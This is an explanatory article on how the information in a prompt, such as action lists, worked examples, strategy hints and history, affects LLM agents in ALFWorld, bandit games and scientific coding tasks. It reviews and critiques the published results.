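# How Prompt Quality Affects Language Models That Choose Actions, and What This Means for Reliability

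## What is a language-model policy, and what does its prompt contain?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots are the familiar use, but developers also connect these models to games, web browsers and robots, where software repeatedly queries the model for the next action. The text the model receives each time is its prompt. A model used this way is called a language-model policy, and its output at each step is the decision. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and reward, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, and an agent is whatever follows that rule.

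How well such an agent performs depends on its prompt as well as its model. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested one small model in a simple grid game where it had to find and pick up an object. It succeeded in 17% of attempts with a sparse prompt and in 81% with a fuller one. Prompt sensitivity is the change in an agent's results when only its prompt changes.

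### Choosing actions one after another

Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, give the standard description of such problems. A state is a complete configuration of the world. An action is something the agent can do, and a transition function gives the state that follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to one of a set of goal states. An episode is a single attempt, which runs from the initial state until the agent succeeds or reaches a step limit.

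Often the agent does not receive the whole state. It gets an observation, a partial view, and has to keep track of the rest.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all of this with a text version of a household simulator, which has 120 rooms and six types of task, such as heating or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere. The agent types short commands, and the game prints what happens. Objects may be inside drawers or cabinets that the agent must first open. If a command fails, the game prints only "Nothing happens".

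A prompt printed in *ProAS* (2026) contains the task "put two book in bed" (the grammar is the game's own). The agent has looked at a side table with an alarm clock, a CD and a pencil on it, then at an empty shelf, and now stands in front of a closed drawer. The locations of both books are part of the state but not of the observation. *StateAct* (2024) lists the steps for tasks of this type: find one object, put it down at the destination, then find the other. Success in this game means completing the full instruction, according to *Multi²* (2026), so the agent gets no credit for partial progress.

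### The policy as a probability

At step t the agent has a history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), that is, every observation so far and every action in between. A policy gives each possible action a probability in the light of that history, written π(a | h). With a language model two more things belong in the formula. One is the model's weights θ, the numbers that training has set. The other is the prompt p:

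π(a | h, p; θ)

This is the probability of action a, given history h and prompt p, for a model with weights θ. The model receives everything as a single text, so p here means the part a person writes beforehand, and h means the record the harness adds during the episode. The harness is the software around the model that builds the model's input, runs the actions and returns the results.

Most people who use a model cannot change θ, because the provider has fixed it, and they do not choose h, because the run produces it. They can choose only p and a few settings such as the temperature, which controls how far the output strays from the most likely words. *DORA Explorer* (2026) includes the temperature in its version of the formula. Fernandes and colleagues treat choosing p as an optimization problem. They write J for the total reward that an agent collects on average, with later rewards counting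 for less, and look for the prompt that maximizes J while the weights stay fixed. In their words, the search moves "from parameter space to prompt space".

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) omits the prompt from its formula, π(a | h), and identifies the policy with the model's internal parameters. By that definition, a model with a new prompt is still the same policy, whereas Fernandes and colleagues count it as a different one. The gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason to prefer their definition.

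The formula doesn't specify how text becomes an action. Usually the model writes freely and the harness extracts a command from the text; in *DORA Explorer*, any output without a usable command counts as invalid. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, instead score every permitted action. They multiply the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each action, but this alone would give long commands lower scores. If each token has probability 0.5, a one-token command scores 0.5 and a four-token command scores 0.0625. To correct for length, they take the nth root of the score for a command of n tokens, which makes both scores 0.5. They then divide each score by the sum over all permitted actions so that the probabilities add up to one. This kind of agent can choose only permitted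 actions. Much of what a prompt contains is there to prevent agents that write freely from naming impossible ones.

### The parts of a prompt

The **task description** states the goal, the rules and the available actions. Its position in the prompt varies between papers. *Cortex* (2026) puts the household instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the episode starts. In *ProAS*, the system prompt is one stock line about being a helpful assistant, and the harness puts everything about the household in a message that it rebuilds at each step.

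**Action list.** The action list is part of the task description, but it can matter enough to discuss separately. At the closed drawer, the *ProAS* prompt lists ten commands that the game will accept at that point, among them "open drawer 1" and "go to bed 1". Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the household game with and without such a list. Their no-list prompt still explained the command patterns, for example that one can open a receptacle, but not which commands were valid at the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no extra training for the game, succeeded in 11.48% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it. The game carried out no action on 98% of steps without the list, and still carried out none on 63% of steps when the prompt listed the valid commands.

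**Output format.** The harness has to extract the action from the model's text, so the prompt specifies a format, commonly some reasoning followed by one command between a pair of tags. If the tags are missing, the harness in *Cortex* returns a message that it found no action, so a model can lose the turn even when it chose the right action.

A **worked example** is a solved task for the model to follow. The prompting method ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, relies on worked examples. The *ProAS* prompt has none. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) includes sample interactions in its prompt, along with the step limit, the full list of actions and some advice.

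A prompt can include **strategy hints**, which advise the model on how to act well. These can be a single line. In its household prompt, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) explains that "Nothing happened" means an invalid action and that the model should try other options. Newer harnesses have a slot for advice that is filled automatically. *WikiSkill* (2026) uses a "skill section" for this, and *Gradient Coupling* (2025) uses a set of guidelines that the model is told to follow strictly.

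**History.** The prompt's designer has to decide how much of the agent's history to include. *ProAS* includes the two most recent observations. At step 5, the prompt no longer contains what the agent observed in its first two steps, so if the agent saw one of the books then, the model has no record of it. Fernandes and colleagues compared one remembered step with sixteen, for an agent that handles everything in a single model call. The longer history raised average success over five tasks from 18.5% to 29.3% with the sparse prompt, but by less than one percentage point with the fuller prompt.

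Adding more history to the prompt can also hurt performance. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, navigate to a target in an empty 16-by-16 grid. With only a hand-written task description, the model succeeded 98% of the time. When the researchers added the model's own running summary of its strategy, success fell to zero, below the 11% of an agent that moved at random. An even smaller Qwen model still succeeded 87% of the time with the same addition, so adding a summary doesn't always cause failure.

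Here are two invented prompts for the book task, part by part:

| Part | Good prompt | Poor prompt | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Two books must end up on the bed | "Deal with the books" | Goal missing |
| Action list | Every command valid right now | None | Information missing |
| Output format | Reasoning, then one command between tags | "What would you do next?" | Information missing |
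| Worked example | Two phones carried to a sofa, one after the other | A pie heated and put on a table | Unsuitable |
| Strategy hint | Open closed drawers and look inside | "Books lie in plain sight, so leave drawers shut" | Wrong |
| History | Every place searched so far | The last step only | Information missing |

### Rewording, omission and wrong information

The faults in the table are of different kinds, and none involves wording. People who call a model "sensitive to its prompt" can mean any of three things.

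Rewording a prompt changes its form but keeps its information. Aissi and colleagues count a formulation as preserving information if the best possible policy that reads it can earn as much reward as the best possible policy that works from the original observations and goals. They wrote four versions of one prompt that meet this condition, so an ideal reader would act identically on all four. The first separates the actions, goal, observation and inventory with line breaks, the second changes their order, the third wraps them in tags, and the fourth is ordinary prose.

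An omission deprives the agent of something it could have used. The missing action list in Che and colleagues' experiment is one example. Fernandes and colleagues provide another, in which the missing information was later added. In their hardest task, the agent must put one object next to another, and its "drop" command places the object on the square directly in front of the agent. The starting prompt did not explain this. An agent built from two model calls, one to describe the scene and one to act, succeeded in 8.3% of episodes. After an automatic search added three sentences about where to stand when dropping an object, it succeeded in 72.5%.

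Wrong or unsuitable information is worse than missing information in one respect, because it misleads a model that follows its instructions faithfully. When Fernandes and colleagues let the search keep every edit, even harmful ones, performance on the same task peaked at 70% and ended at 8.3%. The final prompt contained a rule to drop the object only when directly facing the target, followed shortly by a rule to turn away from the target before dropping it. The researchers attribute the decline to this contradiction, although the search had also made other edits between the peak and the end. The worked example about pie is a subtler case of unsuitable information, because everything in it is true but it is still a poor guide to finding books.

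What a drop in success means depends on how the prompt was changed. If the prompt was only reworded, the model is at fault, because the prompt still contained all the information it needed. If information was left out, a person might have failed too. If information was wrong, the model may have done exactly what its instructions required.

Real comparisons seldom keep the three apart. In the comparison at the start (17% versus 81%), the fuller prompt adds winning conditions and advice on exploring, but the sparse prompt, which comes with the BALROG game benchmark, also contains mistakes. It describes "pick up" as taking the object below the agent, when the game takes the object in front, and it suggests "toggle", the command for doors, for objects the agent wants to pick up. We can't tell from the two numbers how much of the gap comes from the missing advice and how much from these errors.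 Such mistakes are easy to make. The household prompt in *Watch Every Step!*, for example, prints the command for taking an object as "task obj from recep", where the game's verb is "take".

### The same prompt twice

Results also vary between runs with the same setup. This run-to-run variation arises partly because a model normally draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes. Fernandes and colleagues note that fixing the random seed did not make their runs fully repeatable, because of rounding on the graphics chips and the way the server groups requests. When their two-call agent, with its sparse prompt, tried to open doors in the same 20 room layouts six times, its success rate ranged from 30% to 65%.

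Chance accounts for most of that spread. For 20 independent episodes with a true success rate near one half, the standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the six runs was 13. Two runs with the same prompt can easily end 15 points apart, so a 15-point lead over 20 episodes is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 81%, because the sparse prompt's six runs lay between 10% and 25%, and the fuller prompt's between 75% and 90%.

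A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. In the household game with the action list, Che and colleagues gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each task. It solved 56% of the tasks at least once, though its success rate with the same prompt was 11.48% per attempt.

### When the model does not choose the action

A language model can also inform decisions without making them, by supplying estimates to a planner, an algorithm that compares courses of action and picks one. Aghzal and colleagues describe systems in which the model estimates how likely an object is to be in a certain place. In the book task, the model might estimate a 30% chance that the book is in the drawer and a 60% chance that it is on the desk, and the planner would weigh these estimates against the walking distance. A bad prompt then distorts the estimates, which may or may not change the action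 the planner picks.

The model can instead write a program that simulates the world. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Lehrach and colleagues have the model turn a game's rules and some sample play into Python code, which a search algorithm then uses to look ahead. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such a program must provide: the state that follows an action, the legal actions, whose turn it is, the rewards, and what each player can observe. The model writes the program before the game, and the search picks the moves. Lehrach and colleagues say that a model used directly as a policy often makes illegal moves and plays shallowly. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a search that used programs written by a model beat the same model choosing its own moves by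 29 games to 1 at Connect Four.

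## What happens when the examples in the prompt do not match the task?

Sometimes the worked examples in a prompt do not suit the task, as when an example about a pie is used for the book task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such a mismatch. They changed a popular prompt for the household game ALFWorld in twelve ways and ran the game with each version. When both worked examples came from a different type of task, each of the four models succeeded in less than 7% of games.

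### Thoughts between actions

The prompt came from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary agent in a text game picks each output from a set A of game commands. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text, and calls an output from L a "thought". A thought changes nothing in the game, but it stays in the prompt and can influence later actions. In one example, the agent must put an apple on a side table. It first writes a thought listing places where the apple is likely to be, such as the fridge and the dining tables, and then types "go to fridge 1".

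The model picks up this pattern from two worked examples, each a full transcript of thoughts, commands and replies from the game. ALFWorld has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, cleaning it first, heating it first, cooling it first, examining an object under a lamp, and putting two objects in the same place. Yao and colleagues wrote three transcripts for each type and used every ordered pair as a prompt, which gave six prompts per type. The examples were always of the same type as the task.

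Google's PaLM model solved 71% of the 134 test games with the best of these two-example prompts, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an older agent trained on 100,000 expert solutions for each task type reached 37%. Yao and colleagues described ReAct's performance as robust to the choice of prompt. That description is too strong given the 23-point gap between the best and worst prompts, and they never tested an example of the wrong task type.

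### Twelve changes to one prompt

Verma and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2024 on three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and GPT-4) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They report using all 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models. To save money, they used only 60 games, ten of each type, for GPT-4 and Claude.

Some of the changes affect only the thoughts in the examples. One version gathers all the thoughts at the start of each example, and another also removes the names of objects and places from them. The "placebo" version replaces every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Other changes affect the whole example. In the version with shortest solutions, for instance, the agent walks straight to the apple as if it knew where the apple was. The table gives success rates in percent.

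| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Same, without specific names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Thoughts in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Two failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
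| Failed actions, with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Other goal location, pointless repetition | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one per task type | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One example of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

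The last row shows the central result. When both examples came from another task type, Claude went from 34 successes in 60 games to 4, and GPT-4 from 14 to none. A single matching example prevented this drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude, but GPT-3.5-Instruct still lost more than half its successes. Using six examples did no clear harm either, as long as one matched. The researchers placed the matching example last because GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with that order.

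Mismatching both examples still caused a severe loss when Verma and colleagues gathered the thoughts at the start. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4%, though this was a smaller proportional drop than with the original prompt.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

With 60 games and a success rate near one half, chance can move a score by about 12 points either way. Two such scores have to differ by roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 134 games, they have to differ by about 12 points. By this standard, only mismatching both examples, out of the twelve changes, clearly hurt all four models.

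In the synonym test, Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", while the game kept its own names. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6%, GPT-4 lost ten points, Claude lost four games out of 60, and GPT-3.5-Instruct gained slightly. However, their printed prompt shows that the replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "potato" into "saucepanato" and "open" into "oballpointpen". The example therefore showed the agent typing the wrong command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", so we can't tell whether the synonyms or the wrong command hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo.

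Placebo thoughts made no clear difference to the three OpenAI models, which is some evidence against the idea that ReAct works because of what the thoughts contain. But Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, or 16 fewer successes in 60 games, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence is wrong for Claude.

Shortest solutions more than doubled GPT-4's score, from 23.3% to 50%. The other three models scored somewhat lower, by amounts that chance could explain.

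The paper's text also overstates the results in its table elsewhere. It describes Claude as severely affected by synonyms and by changed goal locations, but those losses were four and six games, respectively. It also says that one mismatched example significantly reduces performance, although two of the four models scored slightly higher with one. The evidence that two mismatched examples reduce performance is stronger.

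The 1.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo is odd because no whole number of successes in 134 games gives that figure, while one success in 60 does. Either the run was smaller than stated or the researchers averaged over task types, but the drop is large in both cases.

### A low starting point

Three of the four models scored well below PaLM's 57% average with the original prompt, although all of them were newer than PaLM. Something about the ReAct prompt evidently did not suit them.

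*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the journal version of the same study, adds a prompt with the same examples but no thoughts. A GPT-4 version that succeeded in 26.7% of games with ReAct succeeded in 70% with this prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did a little better without the thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did worse. The printed prompt for the "failed actions" row also contains no thoughts, so GPT-4's gain there may have come mostly from removing the thoughts rather than from adding failed actions.

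Output format had effects as large as those of mismatched examples. Claude scored 0% with the original prompt until the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%, averaged over six runs. In the journal version, GPT-4o scored 0% with every prompt because it wrote justifications around its commands, and the harness could not read the commands. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser because they wanted to treat all models alike. That choice is defensible, but it means we cannot tell from the 0% score whether GPT-4o could work out what to do.

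The journal version also reports results with mismatched examples for the GPT-4 version that scored 70%. The model succeeded in 3.3% of games, down from 26.7% with matching examples. The paper does not report a mismatch test without thoughts, where the success rate could have fallen much further.

The published results also contain some inconsistencies. The 2024 paper and the journal paper report the same GPT-4 scores, but the journal paper attributes them to an older version of GPT-4. The baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct rose from 44.7% to 50.7% between the papers, while its other scores stayed the same. The printed confidence intervals fit 100 games, not 60 or 134, which makes them too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. These problems don't cast doubt on the fall from 34 games to 4, but they are a reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

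Bhambri and colleagues also tested ReAct on WebShop, an online shopping game. PaLM had succeeded in 40% of tasks with this method, but their models succeeded in only 1% to about 7%. They suggest this is because their randomly chosen tasks resembled the example less closely, but with scores this low, the experiment can't separate that explanation from others.

### Retrieval or reasoning?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve an approximate answer from the examples rather than reason. They argue that because the six task types share the same rules and up to 80% of their actions, an agent that reasons should be able to learn the game from examples of any one type.

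The trouble lies in the remaining actions. For the OpenAI models, the prompt consisted of a one-line introduction, the two examples and the task. It had no action list, so the model could learn the game's commands only from the examples. The mismatched pairs were as follows:

| Task | Examples | Command the examples lack |
|---|---|---|
| Put | Examine | Put |
| Clean | Cool | Clean |
| Heat | Put | Heat |
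| Cool | Put two | Cool |
| Examine | Clean | Switch on a lamp |
| Put two | Heat | None |

In five of the six pairs, the examples leave out a command that the task requires. Even a perfect reasoner would have to guess the command's exact form, and a wrong guess returns only "Nothing happens". Che and colleagues' experiment without an action list showed how damaging missing commands can be.

A transcript in the journal version fits this explanation. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf, but the examples were about examining objects. The agent found the pencil, went from shelf to shelf without managing to put it down, and eventually noted that no household members were available to help. But an agent with matching examples got stuck at the same point in the same task, so the transcript is not decisive.

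In two smaller experiments, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples that showed every command it needed but came from a different kind of task. When the examples showed how to put down one object and the task was to put down two, success fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, and the task was just to put an object somewhere, success fell from 18% to zero. Missing commands therefore cannot be the only reason mismatched examples lower success, at least for this model, although the number of games was small (the full test set has only 17 two-object games).

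The results suggest that the models take a sequence of steps from the example and fill in new objects and places, which is more than retrieving an answer. The test games take place in unfamiliar rooms with different objects, so copying an example word for word would fail. Changing the goal location and adding pointless repetition to the examples made no clear difference to any model. This still falls short of planning, since the models struggle when the sequence itself has to change.

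In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote such a routine as a script with a fixed sequence of steps for each task type. The script searches places in order of how often they held the object in the training games, and at each stop it checks only whether the object is there. It solved all 134 test games. High success with matching examples is therefore not good evidence of reasoning, and Verma and colleagues were right to question it.

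A model may fail a task because of its prompt rather than because it cannot reason. One GPT-4 version scored 26.7% with one prompt and 70% with another, on the same type of task and with matching examples both times, so it clearly has abilities that the weaker prompt fails to bring out. *LLMs Can Plan Only if We Tell Them* (Sel, 2025) makes a broader case against the sceptics. It reports that an improved version of the Algorithm-of-Thoughts prompting method outperformed earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks, without outside help. This is evidence that models can plan, although, as the paper's title implies, they may need the right prompt.

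A direct test would combine mismatched examples with a full list of commands. If the success rate recovered, missing information would be the main cause of the failures. If it stayed near zero, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

### Models since 2024

The mismatch result concerns models from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026. The journal version appeared in May 2025, but its latest household runs with GPT-4 date from September 2024. The newer models tested, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero even with matching examples, so their results cannot show the effect of mismatch.

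Newer results with ReAct don't settle the issue, because the experiments did not vary whether the examples matched the task. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, solved 61% of the 134 games with ReAct. It solved 96% of the simple put tasks but only 41% of the two-object tasks. With other methods, the same model scored between 89% and 97% overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash with ReAct often got stuck on invalid actions, and the paper gives no score for it. These results suggest that a prompt can still limit a much stronger model.

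Many developers now train models on the game instead of relying on examples. Chen and Chen tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B after such training had raised its success rate from 18.7% to 91.8%. The model still solved 74.6% of games when they blanked out every observation and left only the task, past actions and the list of valid actions. When they replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", the model rarely changed its next move. Training can evidently remove the need for a matching example and still leave an agent that follows a routine.

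Transferring skills between task types also remains a research problem. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that every household task in ALFWorld begins with finding an object, so a well-trained agent should be able to reuse that skill. It reports that agents still struggle with these tasks, of both familiar and new types.

### Missing examples in an engineering agent

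In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that an agent depended strongly on the examples in its prompt. This agent is not a language-model policy, because it does not act step by step. Its model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads a description of a loaded beam and writes a program, which engineering software runs to calculate the forces at the supports.

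The researchers removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each version 500 times on three tasks. With the full prompt, the agent was right in 100%, 99.8% and 99.6% of runs. Without the examples of how to use particular software functions, these figures fell to 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%. Most errors involved misplaced loads or misplaced points along the beam. Without the one complete worked example, the agent failed every time, because its programs had missing or disordered parts.

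The results on the three tasks suggest that similarity matters here too. The function examples show a load at a single point within a stretch of spread-out load. The first two tasks have this arrangement, and performance on them dropped most when the examples were removed. In the third task, the point load lies outside the stretch, and the agent still succeeded in most runs without the examples.

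However, these are omissions, not mismatches. The closest thing to a mismatch is the third task with the full prompt. The beam in that task is fixed at one end and free at the other, and the prompt contains no example of such a beam, yet the agent was right 99.6% of the time. The examples carried over to a new case, with some help from the rest of the prompt. Success fell to 78.4% without the instructions to reason through the problem before writing code, and to 55.6% without the rules about which blocks of code to include.

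## How much depends on the task description and the strategy hints?

Besides worked examples, a prompt can help an agent by giving it facts, such as "drop puts the object on the square in front of you", and advice, such as "try each option before settling on one". Task descriptions are mostly facts, and strategy hints are mostly advice.

If the prompt omits a hint, a good enough reasoner could work out the same strategy from the goal and the rules, but reasoning cannot replace a missing rule that the agent has no way to discover. Advice and facts sometimes overlap. For example, "open closed drawers and look inside" is advice, but it also implies that drawers can hold things. Still, the distinction explains much of the disagreement about how far prompts matter. Decisive facts have produced large gains in experiments, while advice has produced less consistent results.

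### Four levels of information

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison. It tested coding agents, whose actions are steps such as reading a file or running a program, on four scientific tasks. Three of the tasks are estimating the redshift of galaxies (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched their light) from images, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on) and predicting how RNA molecules fold. On each of these, a published specialist model does far better than the language model alone, and the agent has to find this specialist in its workspace and operate it correctly. The fourth task is answering astronomy questions, which the language model does better than the specialist.

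The researchers varied five things:

- **Information:** four levels, from the bare task description to a full recipe.
- **Reasoning:** none, reasoning that the harness discards after each step, or reasoning that stays in the prompt.
- **Verification:** four levels, from no instruction to check the answer to an instruction not to submit it without convincing evidence.
- **Time:** 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
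- **Model:** three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters.

They ran every combination, which is called a full factorial design. Each of the 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations ran five times on each task to allow for run-to-run variation, for 8,640 runs in total.

The table uses the galaxy task as an example of what each information level contains. Each level includes everything in the levels above it. The percentages are the share of finished runs that did little or no better than predicting the average redshift for every galaxy.

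| Level | What the prompt adds | Failures with 5 minutes | Failures with 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89% | 92% |
| Identity | The name of the right specialist | 84% | 84% |
| Interface | How to load and call it | 76% | 66% |
| Protocol | A full recipe with code | 0% | 0% |

The name helped little because the agents ran the right specialist in 99% of all runs anyway. But they usually missed a preparation step. The specialist needs images with a particular brightness adjustment and crop, and its output is close to useless without them. The recipe explains this step and supplies the code for it and for the rest of the calculation, including the number of similar galaxies to compare. With the recipe, every finished run reached the specialist's reference score.

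To compare the five factors, Wiedmann and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the language model and the specialist the agent closed:

G = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the language model's score without an agent or specialist, and R is the specialist's reference score. On the promoter task, B is −0.030 and R is 0.746, so an agent that scores 0.625 closes 84% of the gap. The effect size of a factor is the difference in average G between its best and worst levels, divided by the standard deviation among repeated runs of the same setup. The table gives the range over the three tasks where the specialist is better.

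| Factor | Three Qwen models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.45 to 1.93 | 0.52 to 1.68 |
| Model | 0.17 to 1.25 | Not varied |
| Reasoning | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Time | 0.14 to 0.26 | 1.59 to 1.88 |
| Verification | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks with the Qwen models. The same was true with Step-3.7-Flash, an open model from another company, and on two medical tasks that the researchers added later.

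Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, was the exception. Time mattered more than information on all three tasks, although information still had a large effect on two of them. The reason is unclear, but faster text generation does not explain it, because Sonnet took fewer steps per minute than the open models and spent more of its time running code.

This kind of effect size depends on how far apart the levels are. The information levels run from nothing to a nearly complete solution, while the models are three sizes from one family. On the galaxy task, almost all of the effect came from the final level. With five minutes, the average score was a little worse at the interface level than with no added information (−0.61 against −0.43, where predicting the average redshift would score 0). The result therefore means that a recipe for the decisive step, which somebody has to know to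 write it, beats a larger model. It does not mean that a somewhat fuller description does.

Less information also made the agents slower and more expensive. When asked to predict their own scores, agents with less information overestimated by more, which matters for safety as well as cost. Extra time did not make up for missing facts. On the galaxy task, the average score with no added information fell from −0.43 with five minutes to −0.71 with twenty. At the interface level, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38.

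The verification instructions are strategy hints, so the same experiment lets us compare facts and advice directly. Advice to check the answer had the smallest effect of all five factors and barely changed what the agents did. Agents checked their answers against some reference in 19% of runs with the weakest instruction and 22% with the strongest. In about three quarters of runs, they checked only the format. When the agents instead had a tool that scored the current answer against the true solution, the share of runs with a reference check roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task. Few real users could supply such a tool, but a weaker one, such as a set of test cases with known answers, might work the same way.

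### A correct recipe for the wrong tool

More information in the prompt lowered scores on the astronomy questions. The language model alone answered 97% correctly and the specialist 67%, so agents should have ignored the specialist, but they used it in 99.8% of runs. Their accuracy was about 71% when the prompt explained how to call the specialist and 62% when it contained a full recipe for using it. Like the pie example in the book task, the recipe was correct but unsuitable.

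A medical version of this test gave a more extreme result. On exam questions, the language model alone scored 94% and the specialist scored 42%. Every agent relied on the specialist, and the best run scored 49%.

The recipe cannot fully explain the preference for the specialist, because agents showed it even with no added information. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents assume a specialist must be better, or that they explore too little. Their system prompt may also have contributed. In it, they advise the agent to rely on authoritative sources "rather than guessing", which an agent could easily take as a reason not to answer from its own knowledge. They did not test the prompt without this advice.

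### Getting GPT-4 to explore

An older paper, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), tested a strategy hint on a much simpler problem. Models played a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The main version had five buttons and 100 rounds. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. A player who settles too soon on the button that has paid best so far may never find out which one is best.

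The researchers built 32 prompts from five two-way choices. The cover story was about either buttons or advertisements. The prompt either did or did not suggest balancing exploration against using what the model had already learned. The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. The model had to either name one button or give a probability for each, and it either could reason first or had to answer directly.

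They counted how often a model never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. These are the results for GPT-4 (the version from June 2023) with ten runs per prompt:

| Prompt | Runs that never returned to the best button |
|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 10 |
| Exploration hint only | 7 of 10 |
| Summarised history only | 6 of 10 |
| Request to reason only | 5 of 10 |
| All three | 3 of 10 |
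| All three, with a closing reminder to reason | 0 of 10 |

For comparison, an algorithm that always picks the button with the best average so far failed in this way in 48% of runs, and Thompson sampling, a standard method for exploring, did so in 1%. None of the three changes clearly helped by itself. The full combination was the only setup, for any model, that explored well and then concentrated on the better buttons. In a longer test of 200 rounds, it failed in only one of 40 runs.

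Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that the summary was essential, because five of 40 runs failed when they replaced it with the raw list. But chance could easily explain the difference between one failure and five, and the median run with the raw list earned slightly more. The researchers consider rewards over so few rounds too noisy to rank the prompts, which is reasonable, but similar caution applies to the failure counts. The prompt mattered less when the problem was easier. With four buttons and a larger gap between them, most of the GPT-4 prompts avoided this failure.

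Later work supports the point that the form of the history matters. Monea and colleagues (2024) and Nie and colleagues (2024) tested harder bandits, in which the best option depends on the situation, and again found that models explored poorly without help. Including only a random sample of past rounds helped, as did worked examples and extra training, but standard algorithms still did better. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with the original five-button problem. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both explored well when the prompt asked for reasoning and probabilities, and corrected past results for how likely the model had been to choose each button. Without that correction, both models had problems again.

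### When a summary hides the pattern

Park and colleagues also found a case where a summary made GPT-4 much worse. They measured performance by regret, the difference between the agent's total loss and the total loss of the best single option in hindsight:

Regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(πₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

Here ℓₜ(πₜ) is the agent's expected loss in round t, and ℓₜ(a) is the loss from option a. In most of the experiments, the agent saw the loss from every option after each round, so it did not need to explore. The prompts included an instruction to use the history but no advice on how. GPT-4 still had low regret on many loss sequences, sometimes lower than standard algorithms.

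In the case where the summary hurt performance, GPT-4 chose between two options for 500 rounds. At first, one option had a loss of 10 and the other a loss of 0, and these swapped each round. From some round on, the first option always had a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 0. Given the full list of losses, GPT-4 had negative regret, meaning it did better than it would have by always choosing the same option. Given only each option's total loss, its regret was much larger than that of the standard algorithms.

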